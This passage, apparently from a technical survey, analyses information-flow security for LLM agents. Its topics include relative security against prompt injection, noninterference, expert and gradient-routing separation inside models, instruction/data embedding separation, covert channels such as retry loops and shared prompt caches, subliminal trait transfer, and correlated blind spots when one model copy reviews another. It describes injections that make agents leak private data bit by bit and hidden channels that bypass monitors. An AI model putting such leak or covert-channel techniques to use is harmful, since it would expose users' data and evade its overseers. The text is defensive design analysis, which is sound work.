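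Of the 25 example agents, ten are secure and nine leak. Whether the other six are secure depends on what the outsider can see or on what the model and its injected programs can do. For most of the ten secure agents, the verdict covers only the attack in the example. The verdict for Meeting Reply, for instance, covers an email that says "send your calendar" but not every possible email.

The comparison also misses some leaks through the number of messages. In Allow-List, an injection fetches a permitted newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and tries a forbidden address if it is 1, so an outsider who notices whether a request went out learns the bit. The definition for outsiders who can measure time detects this leak, but the definition for outsiders who can't measure time misses it, because it compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the outsider between consecutive untrusted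 reads.

A monitor that denies every call passes the test trivially. The reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't do anything useful either, so the two agents don't differ. Anyone who reports that an agent is relatively secure should also report how many tasks it completes.

A more serious limitation is that most current agents have no fixed plan. In the ordinary agent loop, and in FIDES, the model chooses each call after seeing earlier results. Without a plan there is no reference agent, so the definition doesn't apply. Dongol excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. The framework also doesn't cover attacks that do damage without leaking anything, such as making the agent delete files.

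The plan has to be correct too. If the Planner mistakenly writes a plan that sends the user's password to a stranger, the reference agent also sends it, so the real agent passes.

Adding or removing one permission can change whether an agent is secure. An agent that can only read the inbox or only fetch web pages is secure, but one that can do both can leak, much like Spera's pairs of capabilities. Removing a permission can also make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan deliberately sends a secret to an outsider, and an injection also puts the secret into a web address. The agent passes because the outsider was going to learn the secret anyway. If someone revokes the sending tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, but the injection still does, so the agent fails. Engineers therefore have to repeat the analysis after every change to the monitor's rules, including changes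 that only remove permissions.

### Choosing a rule for each flow of the mail assistant

A design can include three mechanisms, declassification, endorsement and limits on capacity, and relative security is a way to judge the design. The right mechanism depends on who asked for the flow and how much information it has to carry.

When the User asks the assistant to send a private record, the Monitor must declassify it. A limit on how much information can be released would not help here, since the User may want to send a whole file. The declassification rule should be robust, so the User must choose both the record and the recipient. If the message also contains text from the Reader, a stranger may have influenced the wording, so the User can approve the exact message.

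A capacity limit suits decisions that depend on incoming mail. Suppose the User says, "If any of today's emails asks for a meeting, tell my secretary." The Planner can write a plan with a branch, and the Monitor can choose which branch to follow based on the Reader's yes-or-no answer. The Planner still learns nothing from the mail, so the flow policy needs no new arrow. A stranger can cause a pointless note to be sent to the secretary, but this is tolerable.

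The Monitor's questions to the Reader need their own rule, because a question can contain private data. Dongol's Untagged Dual LLM divides work between two models in the same way. In one example, its plan gives the reading model the user's notes and a stranger's email, then sends the model's reply to the stranger. An injection makes the model quote the notes. Labels stop this, but they also block legitimate replies in that example, because every reply depends on the notes. Labels that track only data would also miss a private bit revealed by the choice between two public messages, as with the two leaflets in the previous section. The specification should therefore forbid private records in any question to the Reader.

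Replies to strangers about the User's availability are the best case for relative security, because the User wants to disclose something to people nobody can list in advance. The Reader answers only whether an email is a meeting request, and the Monitor fills in the free hours from the Store. If the plan uses nothing else from the email, an injection can only flip that answer. An honest email could have produced the same answer, so the stranger learns nothing extra. The plan still permits the stranger to collect the User's free hours by asking every day. If the User minds, the plan needs to limit how often one sender gets a reply.

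## Dividing the inside of a learned component

The mail assistant's specification treats the Reader as one box, and the conservative rule gives each output a label at least as restrictive as the label on every input the Reader has received. The rule would restrict outputs much less if the specification could also describe flows inside the network. If one part of the Reader handled private text, another part handled public text, and nothing passed from the private part to the public one, some of the Reader's outputs could stay public. Because the Reader has no declared internal modules, a designer has to find a boundary in the trained network or build one in before training.

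### Shared paths in a transformer

Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its context and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. In an attention layer, each token collects information from itself and the tokens before it. The layer computes a score sⱼ for each of these n tokens and gives token j the weight

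wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

An exponential is never zero, so every earlier token gets some weight, however irrelevant it is. If a stranger's email comes before the model's answer, a path leads from every word of the email to the answer. Standard transformers rule out flow only from later tokens to earlier positions, by setting the weight of every later token to exactly zero. This does little for secrecy, because the model writes its answer after everything else in the context.

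The layers also share a channel, the residual stream, which is the running total of a token's initial vector and the results that each layer adds to it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) adopts an earlier description of it as the transformer's central communication channel, which all layers read from and write into. In a table of reads and writes, the residual stream would be one object that every layer may read and change, much like the shared queue that broke the mail assistant's policy. The table would therefore have to permit a flow from every layer to every later one.

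Even a single neuron (a unit that holds one number) rarely has a single purpose. A network tracks a great many features, which are properties of the text such as "mentions money", and it usually has fewer neurons than features. It therefore stores the features in superposition, meaning that each feature is a pattern across several neurons and each neuron takes part in several patterns. For example, two neurons can hold three features as directions 120° apart:

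a = (1, 0), b = (−½, √3/2), c = (−½, −√3/2).

To read feature a, a later layer measures how far the two numbers point in direction a. If only a is present, with strength 1, the reading is 1. If b is present too, the reading falls to 1 − ½ = ½, so the reading of a depends on b. Networks can tolerate this because most features are absent from most texts, but a designer can't mark one neuron secret and the other public. Weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, have the same problem because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains. Circuits are small groups of connections that carry out particular tasks.

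### Structural and learned separation

Separation between two parts of a network is structural if no computational path leads from one to the other. It is learned if a path exists but training has left it little used. A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows why this matters. Let x₁ and y₁ be public, let x₂ and y₂ be secret, and let the layer multiply its inputs by this matrix:

```
        x1    x2
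y1     0.9    w
y2     0.3   0.8
```

The entry 0.3 is allowed because public data may flow to a secret output. The entry w determines how much the secret input x₂ affects the public output y₁. If w = 0, then y₁ = 0.9x₁ for every value of x₂, which proves noninterference for this layer on all inputs.

If w = 0.01, there is no such proof. With x₁ = 1, changing x₂ from 0 to 1 moves y₁ from 0.90 to 0.91, and a test that rounds to one decimal place finds no difference. But x₂ = 300 moves it by 3, and a later layer that multiplies y₁ by 100 makes even the small difference large. Anyone who knows x₁ and sees y₁ exactly can compute the secret:

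x₂ = (y₁ − 0.9x₁) / 0.01.

If a designer can guarantee that x₂ always lies between 0 and 1, they can prove that x₂ changes y₁ by at most 0.01. This bound on the size of the flow at that layer may be useful, but noninterference requires no flow.

The zero has to be there in every layer. If a second layer with matrix V follows the first layer W, the combined effect of x₂ on the public output is

v₁₁w₁₂ + v₁₂w₂₂.

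If w₁₂ is zero but v₁₂ isn't, the secret passes through the secret intermediate value and reaches the public output one layer later. A tool can look for such routes with the same reachability check it uses on the mail assistant's arrows. The check must also cover the steps between layers, because most transformers repeatedly divide a whole vector by a measure of its size, which makes every number in the vector depend on all the others. Even if all the required weights are zero, the network would still leak at this step unless its designer normalised the public and secret parts separately.

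### Looking for modules in trained networks

Ordinary training might produce some separation on its own. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) looks for it in the pattern of connections by treating the network as a graph of neurons and dividing the graph into 12 clusters. It scores the division with the n-cut, which roughly compares the weight of the connections leaving each cluster with the total weight of its neurons' connections. A low n-cut means that neurons connect mainly within their own cluster. To judge whether a network's n-cut is low, the method shuffles the weights within each layer to make 50 comparison networks and measures their n-cuts too. An earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used the same measure and reported the result given in its title. Pruned networks are ones from which the developer has deleted many weak connections.

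A surprisingly modular network can still be useless for a security argument. If a cluster's connections have a total weight of 100 and the ones leading out of it have a weight of 5, the cluster adds little to the n-cut, but the outgoing connections can easily carry a secret. The clusters also may not correspond to anything a policy mentions, such as private mail.

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) starts from functions instead. For a chosen function, it learns a mask that switches off some weights while the rest still perform the function. If the masks for two functions keep mostly different weights, the network may have separate modules for them. But a mask only identifies weights that are sufficient for the function on the test data, and all the other weights are still on when the full network runs.

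More recent work trains transformers to be weight-sparse, forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) finds that the circuits in such a model for a set of simple tasks are about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense transformer that predicts text about equally well. Removing the few neurons in a circuit severely impairs performance on its task, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

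These zeros are structural, so a tool could search for paths through the remaining connections. But training puts the zeros wherever they reduce accuracy least, which may not be where a policy requires them. A sparse network can still connect every input to every output, and a language model more or less has to, since any word in the context might matter to the answer.

Evidence from July 2026 suggests that large models rely on shared internal patterns for some of their most useful work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic) describes a small set of these patterns, the J-space, that many different tasks use. An outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. According to Anthropic, once the pattern for "France" is active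 there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers kept the model from using the J-space, it still held a normal conversation but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Dividing the J-space between private and public information might therefore damage the abilities that make an agent useful.

Putting a monitor at the J-space instead could let a secret reach the output undetected. Although much passes through the J-space, most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve it.

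### Training data as a flow into the weights

Information also enters a network during training. The mail assistant's diagram has no arrow from the Store to the Reader. But if a developer trains the Reader on the Store's private records, the Reader may repeat a record in a summary even though no record was in its context. A diagram of the running system can't show this flow, because it took place before the system started.

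Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, extend noninterference to cover it. They divide the training data D into domains d₁, …, dₘ, for example one for each department of a company. A user's access policy a is the set of domains that the user may draw on. Two training sets agree for this user, written D =ₐ D′, if every domain in a is the same in both. Let M_D(a, x) be the probabilities of all possible outputs when a model trained on D answers the query x under the policy a. The model satisfies noninterference if, for every x,

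D =ₐ D′ implies M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x).

The definition has the same form as van der Meyden's, with training sets in place of histories. For example, a salesperson without access to the legal department's emails would get exactly the same answers if those emails had been entirely different.

A specification can cover this flow by listing each training set as a component with an arrow to every model trained on it. The rule DIRECT would then reject the arrow from the Store to the Reader, whether the data arrive during training or at run time.

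Trust is harder to label, because developers train language models on vast amounts of public text by strangers and, increasingly, on text generated by other models, which can pass on traits that no reader would notice. If the weights carried the join of the labels of all this text, they would be untrusted, and so would everything the Planner produced. Anyone who labels the Planner's plans as trusted has therefore endorsed its training data. This endorsement is probably unavoidable, but it should be recorded with the others, since a different Planner will need a new one.

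The easiest way to protect private data is to leave it out of training and supply it at run time, when labels can track it. Tiwari and colleagues accept this for many tasks, such as answering specific questions, but argue that training is better for learning a writing style or a large body of specialist knowledge. In their tests, GPT-2 had an average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 55.5 on comments from 50 Reddit forums. Training on comments from the same forums reduced it to 29.8, so a company with a lot of internal mail would have reason to train on it.

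### One expert for each security domain

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "nearly impossible" to separate privileged knowledge in a model's weights cleanly from shared general abilities without degrading the model. The obvious alternatives to division are poor. A separate model for every possible access policy would mean up to 2⁵⁰ models for 50 domains, or about 10¹⁵. A separate model for each access level has less training data, which *DOMBA* (2024) found can substantially reduce its usefulness.

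Tiwari and colleagues start from a model trained only on public data and freeze its weights. For each domain, they add a small expert, a set of extra layers trained only on that domain's data. For each query, a gating function selects a few relevant experts from those the user may use, and the program combines their predictions. The computation excludes the forbidden experts, so the architecture itself prevents them from affecting the output.

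The choice among experts can leak information even when the experts themselves are isolated. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, a small network learns from all the training data which experts to use. Its choices could depend on data from domains the user isn't permitted to see, even if it chose only permitted experts. One safe replacement represents each domain by an average vector and compares the user's text only with the vectors of permitted domains. Each selected expert's weight in the combined output depends on how well it predicted the preceding text.

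A faster gating function in the same paper seems to violate the definition. It sorts all the domains into clusters in advance, finds the cluster nearest to the user's text, and picks experts only from that cluster. Tiwari and colleagues recompute the centre of each cluster from the permitted domains alone, but the original sorting also used the forbidden ones.

To see why this matters, put the domains on a line, with permitted domains A at 0 and B at 4 and the user's text at 1. The forbidden domain C may be in either of two places:

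| Position of C | Clusters | Nearest cluster to the text | Experts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | {A, B} and {C} | {A, B} | A and B |
| 5 | {A} and {B, C} | {A} | A |

The answer the user gets depends on what C contains. This leak is small and would be hard to exploit, but the definition allows no leaks. The slower method avoids the leak and adds no noticeable delay for up to tens of thousands of domains, so there is little reason to accept the risk.

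With all 50 forums permitted, the divided model's perplexity was 38% lower than the public model's, compared with 48% lower for a single unprotected model trained on everything. On code from 79 repositories, the reductions were 44–62% for the divided models, depending on the programming language, and about 75% for the unprotected ones. Division therefore loses a noticeable share of the benefit of private data but keeps most of it in nearly every case. For a user with access to only one forum, the average reduction was 11.5%, mainly because one forum is rarely relevant to the query.

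The measured delay was at most 1.9% and the extra memory 13% per processor. These figures slightly understate the overhead, since the system ran its three experts on three graphics processors at once. The tests also used GPT-2 and OPT, which are small and old by current standards.

### FlexOlmo and permissioned models

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, tested a similar idea on a much larger model with 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time. FlexOlmo is meant for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each owner receives a public model and trains one new expert beside it, with the public weights frozen. The owner also trains a vector rᵢ for the router, the part of the model that chooses experts. For each token and layer, with x as the token's current vector, the router gives expert i the score

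rᵢ · x,

and uses the experts with the highest scores. Since every owner trained against the same frozen model, the experts work together when someone combines them, although no expert was ever trained with another owner's. This coordination is important. Without it, the average score in the first test below fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

The developer withdraws a data set by deleting its expert and router vector. The rest of the model did not learn from those data, so it does not have to change. Removing the expert for news made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

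The first test combined a public expert with experts for mathematics, code and educational text, and averaged scores over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, router not tuned | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned | 47.8 |
| Joint training on half the data, same compute | 46.3 |
| Joint training on all the data, twice the compute | 51.5 |

Separation worsens the result by at most a few points here, and some of the gap between 47.8 and 51.5 comes from the extra compute. "Nearly impossible" is too strong for models whose designers build in the separation from the start.

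Tuning the router weakens the guarantee, though. Each owner trains a classifier to pick public texts that resemble the owner's private data, and the developer then adjusts all the router vectors on the combined texts. If one owner withdraws, the other owners' vectors still reflect that owner's choice of texts, which depended on the withdrawn private data. A strict guarantee requires an untuned router or a fresh round of tuning after each withdrawal. Leaving the router untuned lowered the score by 1.1 points, both in this test and in a larger one with eight experts.

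The guarantee also does not cover an expert that is still in the model. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents, sampled ten continuations per document, and counted a document as extracted if any continuation nearly matched the original. They extracted 0.1% of the documents from a model that had not been trained on them, 1.6% from the mathematics expert alone, and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with that expert included. For sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one document.

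*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) makes the experts even smaller by using LoRA adapters, sets of small matrices that adjust a frozen model, with one adapter trained for each domain. Ordinary code checks a user's credentials and activates the right adapter. The proof of correctness depends on this code and on users being unable to tamper with their credentials, and doesn't require understanding what the adapters learned.

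Users who may access several domains are harder to serve. Averaging the outputs of their adapters made performance collapse beyond two domains. Merging the adapters' weights worked better, but performance still fell as the number of domains grew. Training a new adapter for each combination of domains worked best, but it requires up to 2ⁿ adapters for n domains. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier, 2025) reports a way to combine several adapters without further training that matches or beats other mixing methods on two datasets, so fewer adapters may be needed.

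An auditor who can't inspect the code could measure access advantage, which is how much more relevant the model's answers are with the correct domain activated than with a different one. If the relevance scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the advantage is 0.6. A high value is evidence that the adapters specialise, but it can't establish noninterference, because the advantage is the same whether the 0.3 comes from public training data or from a leak.

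### Gradient routing

All these methods require each training text to be labeled with its domain. Mail is easy to label because it has an owner, but something like knowledge of dangerous viruses is hard to label because it is scattered across the web. Gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues' method, tolerates missing labels because it does not keep domains structurally separate during training.

A network learns by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each weight should change. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes according to the text. Let a be the output of a neuron and m a mask that is 1 if the neuron may learn from the current text and 0 if it may not. The program replaces a by

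m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no learning signal through. The sum equals a for either value of m, so the network computes exactly what it would have computed anyway. Only the place where it learns has changed.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and confined what it learned from the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that entry also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which had received no special treatment. They call this effect absorption. Once the chosen region has learned something useful, it also improves predictions on related unlabelled text, which leaves the rest of the network less error from which to learn the same thing.

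Developers can use this to remove knowledge. Cloud and colleagues added spare neurons to a small model, routed what it learned from children's stories about forests and trees into those neurons, and deleted them after training. When some of these stories lacked labels, this method removed the knowledge more thoroughly than retraining without the labelled stories. It also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed text.

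They then tried virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the region raised the loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce, by 1.687 on virology texts and by 1.939 on ordinary web text. A short period of training on web text repaired most of this damage. They then retrained the model on two virology texts to test whether the knowledge would return. The loss ended up 0.182 above its original level on virology and 0.032 above it on web text. This difference is modest evidence of localisation.

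None of this gives noninterference. Until the region is deleted, every part of the model can use the information in it. Even after deletion, the remaining weights may depend on the removed data. In a toy model that predicts u + v, both weights start at 0 and v is the region to be deleted. Training on a text to be forgotten, whose answer is 3, updates only v and sets it to 3. Training on an ordinary text, whose answer is 1, then updates both weights. The prediction is too high by 2, so each weight falls by 1, leaving u = −1. If the forgotten answer had been 5, u would have ended at −2. Anyone who knows how the training went can therefore work out the forgotten answer from u, even after v is deleted.

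The leak comes from the same sharing that makes absorption possible. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older method that keeps its experts separate and uses only one per layer in each computation. Deleting an expert removed the knowledge when the labels were complete, but when even some were missing, the unlabelled forest stories went to the general expert and the knowledge stayed. Separate experts are therefore the better choice when labels are reliable, while gradient routing makes more sense when they have gaps.

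Later versions improve the results but offer the same kind of guarantee. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a better trade-off than data filtering between removing target knowledge and keeping the rest, though training is less compute-efficient. It also finds that the removal holds up against deliberate retraining. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trains several removable modules in one run, so that a developer can offer versions of a model with different dangerous abilities present or absent. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method matched data filtering with full labels and removed abilities far better with partial labels. Isolation improved with model size.

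It is harder to move knowledge out of a model that has already learned it, and the objection to dividing weights is stronger here. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adds removable experts to a trained mixture-of-experts model. With gradient masking alone, the score for target knowledge left in the original weights was 68.4%. The full method, which also promotes forgetting in the original experts, reduced the score only to 64.3%.

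### Instructions and data inside the model

Other methods leave the weights undivided and try to make the network behave as if they were divided. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* and *Permit* (2026) both adjust the network's internal activations according to the user's permissions. The first needs no training, a large practical advantage over building experts. But the private knowledge is still in the weights and can still reach the output. Tests can show that the adjustment usually works, but they can't establish noninterference, which must hold for every query, including ones written to defeat the adjustment.

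The same limit applies to separating instructions from data, which the NCSC said language models cannot do. A standard transformer gives a token the same embedding whether it comes from the user's request or a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (2025) gives the two roles different embeddings by rotating those of data tokens by 90°. For an embedding of only two numbers, this means

(p, q) → (−q, p).

The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it, which lets the network distinguish instruction words from data words from the first layer. The rotation adds no parameters. In tests on several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the method separated instructions from data much better than the standard design, performed about as well on ordinary tasks, and made prompt injections less successful without safety training.

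Part of this protection is structural. Ordinary code decides which tokens to rotate, so a stranger can't write an email whose words get the embeddings of instructions. But a rotation loses no information, and any later layer can undo it with a suitable matrix. The rotated words also pass through the same attention layers and residual stream as the instructions. The network has to learn to treat the rotated words differently from instructions, and it may fail to do so when an email is unusual.

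In the mail assistant, *ASIDE* could mark the Monitor's question as an instruction and the messages from the Inbox as data. This should make it harder for a stranger to take over the Reader and falsify a summary, which the flow policy does not prevent. The Reader must still have no arrow to the Sender. *ASIDE* covers only single exchanges, where each piece of text has a clear role. The Reader fits this setting well because it answers one question at a time. In an ordinary agent loop, the model's own earlier output returns to the context, and someone would have to decide whether it counts as instructions or as data.

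## Finding flows that the specification leaves out

The mail assistant's table of reads and writes has one shared object for each arrow, and the proof that the assistant is secure assumes that its components share nothing else. Real deployments nearly always add other shared objects, such as a log or a counter for failed attempts. If one component can change such an object and another can notice the change, information flows between them. A tool that checks the diagram will miss this flow because the diagram doesn't include the object.

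Engineers call such a route a covert channel if it uses something not normally regarded as a data container. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) gives file locks, busy signals and the passing of time as examples. In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored value and the receiver detects the change. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes and the receiver measures the delay. In a recollection on the website Multicians, a programmer who had worked on the Multics operating system concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel.

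### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's method starts with a table in which each row is an attribute of a shared resource, such as a file's size or whether it is locked, and each column is an operation. The analyst writes R where an operation can read the attribute and M where it can modify it. An operation counts as reading everything that affects its result, including values that only decide which branch of a program runs.

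The mail assistant is small enough that the columns can be components. Suppose its developers deploy it with some common features. When a task fails, the surrounding program calls the Planner again, up to three times, and puts the attempt number and the last error message in the Planner's context. The Planner and the Reader are copies of one model, which the company rents from a provider under one account with a shared limit on requests per minute. All the provider's customers share a prompt cache, which speeds up repeated prompts. The company's support staff read the logs. In the table, "Others" means the support staff and the provider's other customers.

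| Shared resource | Planner | Reader | Monitor | Sender | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| retry counter | R, M | M | M | | |
| error messages | R | M | M | M | |
| rate limit | R, M | R, M | | | |
| prompt cache | R, M | R, M | | | R, M |
| logs | M | M | M | M | R |
| model weights | R | R | | | R |

The User, the Inbox and the Store don't touch any of these directly. A tool can now take each row, pair every component that has an M with every other component that has an R, and look the pair up in the flow policy. This is the test used on the table of reads and writes, applied to things that nobody had thought of as memory. The tool finds 17 violations across ten different pairs, so the assistant has more undeclared flows than declared ones. Four rows contain a flow from Reader to Planner, which the design was meant to prevent.

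The table must also show indirect reads. If one operation reads a value that another modifies, the analyst marks the first as reading everything the second reads, and repeats this until no new marks appear. The Planner reads error messages, which are modified by the Reader, which also reads the emails in the Inbox. The Planner therefore gets an R for the text of strangers' emails, which breaks the rule PLANNER. It also gets an R for the Store's private records, because the Monitor reads them and its refusals produce error messages.

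When a specification leaves an operation's result open, Kemmerer assumes that the result may depend on every shared value. The same assumption is appropriate for a language model, and the conservative rule for labels already includes it.

### Deciding which entries matter

Some of the marks are harmless. Kemmerer allows four conclusions about each one:

- the sender may communicate with the receiver directly anyway;
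- the receiver learns nothing useful;
- the sender and the receiver are the same;
- there is a potential covert channel.

In the mail assistant, an entry cannot be dismissed just because communication through an intermediary is permitted. The Planner may influence the Reader through the Monitor, which the policy relies on to control what passes, but the shared rate limit would let the Planner bypass the Monitor.

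A timing channel also requires the receiver to have a clock. The Planner and the Reader receive only text, so they can't tell whether the cache made them faster unless the program puts the time in their context. This rules out four of the six entries for the prompt cache, but the specification needs a rule that neither model may see the time. The Monitor's time limit on questions would undo this protection if the Planner could find out which questions had expired. The remaining two entries are real channels, because other customers have clocks and could learn something about the Planner's and the Reader's prompts.

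Kemmerer says the matrix raises confidence that every channel has been found but doesn't guarantee it. His method assumes a single processor that runs one process at a time, whereas an agent's components may run simultaneously. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture notes from a UT Austin security course, says the matrix works for storage channels but not for timing channels. Kemmerer did use it to find a timing channel, but only after adding the system clock as a row, so the analyst has to think of the clock first.

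The matrix also needs redoing as the design becomes more detailed. In Kemmerer's example, a formal specification revealed an attribute that was missing from the table based on the English description. Code can add more, such as memory limits that exist only in the implementation. Noninterference analysis is a useful second method. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) compared the strengths of the two methods by applying both to the design of a real system, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target.

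Isolation declared in the specification also has to be tested on the real system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages.

### A retry loop outside the proof

The untracked loop that reruns CaMeL's interpreter after a failure is similar to the retry counter. Garby and colleagues point out that each run starts with clean labels, even though it depends on error messages from the previous run. CaMeL censors these messages to limit what they carry, but has no formal guarantee that this is enough.

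The loop also lets a secret leak one bit at a time through refusals. Most information-flow systems allow one such bit to leak per run, as does the theorem about LLMbda, but CaMeL's loop can repeat the run freely. The specification is wrong because it covers only a single run, while people use the whole loop.

Garby and colleagues moved the loop into the language that tracks labels. This closes the gap, but an untrusted error message would then make every later attempt untrusted, so their agent, Randori, first tests programs on invented data. Testing also avoids the risk that a program fails halfway through a real run, restarts and makes the same payment twice. However, the tests don't reveal violations of the information-flow policy, so a program can pass and still be stopped when it runs on real data.

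A simpler option for the mail assistant is to have the Planner write three alternative plans at the start and the Monitor use the first that passes its checks. The Monitor then never needs to report a failed plan to the Planner.

### Prompt caches shared between customers

A prompt cache stores intermediate results that a model computed for one prompt and reuses them for later prompts that begin with the same text, so the replies to those prompts start sooner. If customers share the cache, how soon one customer's reply starts depends on what another customer recently sent.

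In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited 17 providers in September and October 2024. They compared response times for prompts that might be cached with times for new random prompts. Without a cache, both sets of times would have the same distribution, so they counted a difference as evidence of caching if it was very unlikely to arise by chance (p below 10⁻⁸, with stricter thresholds where they ran several tests). Repeating the comparison with different accounts showed who shared the cache.

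They detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, at least one model had a cache that all customers shared. They informed the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, so these numbers from autumn 2024 may be out of date.

The leak could in principle let someone check a guess about how another customer's prompt began, but Gu and colleagues couldn't reconstruct unknown prompts in practice. Detection was no better than chance for very short prompts. They warn that filled-in forms may be more exposed, because most of the text is known and only a few private details vary.

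An audit can miss a cache. DeepSeek's service reported when it had used its cache, yet the audit found no measurable difference in its response times. Timing tests are therefore not enough, and a specification should also record what the provider promises.

The mail assistant's specification wrongly treated a rented model as a component that turns a context into an output and keeps nothing. It should state who shares the cache. Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user, which should keep much of the speed because different users seldom send prompts with the same long opening. A provider can also delay cached replies until they take as long as uncached ones. Customers then lose the faster replies, but the provider still saves computing power.

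### Text that carries more than its plain meaning

Even a declared arrow can carry more information than its designer intended. The policy lets the Reader send summaries to the Monitor, and the Reader can word a summary in many equally good ways, so its choice of wording can depend on something it wasn't supposed to pass on. A User who approves the message can check its content but not why the Reader chose those words. The Monitor can reduce this flow by extracting a few facts and writing the message from a fixed template.

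Generated training data can also carry a flow that the specification leaves out. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student acquired the trait too. They called this subliminal learning, and also observed it when the data were computer code and when the trait was misaligned behaviour.

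van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the effect in Qwen and found a smaller one in Gemma, but almost none in Ministral. In one test, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. For some animals, the training had the opposite effect and made the student less likely to name them.

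A filter would have had little to detect in the numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A better classifier might score higher, but a person reading the numbers would see nothing unusual.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA adapters. In their tests, it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system message was the same as in training, but in 12.9% without that message. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

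Calling the effect an "artifact" now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found it in a small model when they trained all its weights. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Among students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control, the median increase in that preference was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and 0.8 points when the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed.

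Other tests found no transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between OLMo and Qwen in either direction, for three animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skill at counting letters passed between copies of one model through answers to unrelated questions, but a student built on a different model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%. The main risk is therefore transfer between copies of the same model.

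The effect is also imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's trait in 678 of 900 evaluations. The effect is therefore a poor way to send a chosen message, but a designer who wants to keep one model's traits out of another still has to worry about it.

Restricting the format may not help. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected a weaker effect when the teacher could use only single digits instead of numbers up to 999, but it became stronger. A training set of 10,000 sequences with ten digits each can hold

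10,000 × 10 × log₂ 10 ≈ 332,000 bits,

so even the narrow format left plenty of room. Tang and colleagues showed that much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, and 40–92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models, though only 5–36% in OLMo.

This matters for the mail assistant if its developers train a new Planner on logged summaries from the Reader. The two are copies of one model, which makes traits more likely to transfer. The specification should treat this training as a flow from the Reader to the Planner and forbid it, even if a filter has removed everything that looks like an instruction. These experiments all involved training, so they don't show that a model picks up traits from text it only reads in its context.

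### Copies that act alike without communicating

The last row of the matrix, for the model's weights, has no M because nothing changes them while the assistant runs. Kemmerer drops such rows, since nobody can send a message through a value that never changes. If the provider starts training the model on its customers' conversations, the row gets an M and must be restored.

Dropping the row is correct for information flow, but it hides another problem. Two copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so they may make the same mistake when they are given similar text, even if no information passes between them. Noninterference still holds between the copies, so no flow policy can forbid these shared mistakes.

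Suppose the developers add a Reviewer, a second copy of the Reader's model, to check summaries for false statements. Each copy misses a certain kind of deception with probability p. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss it is

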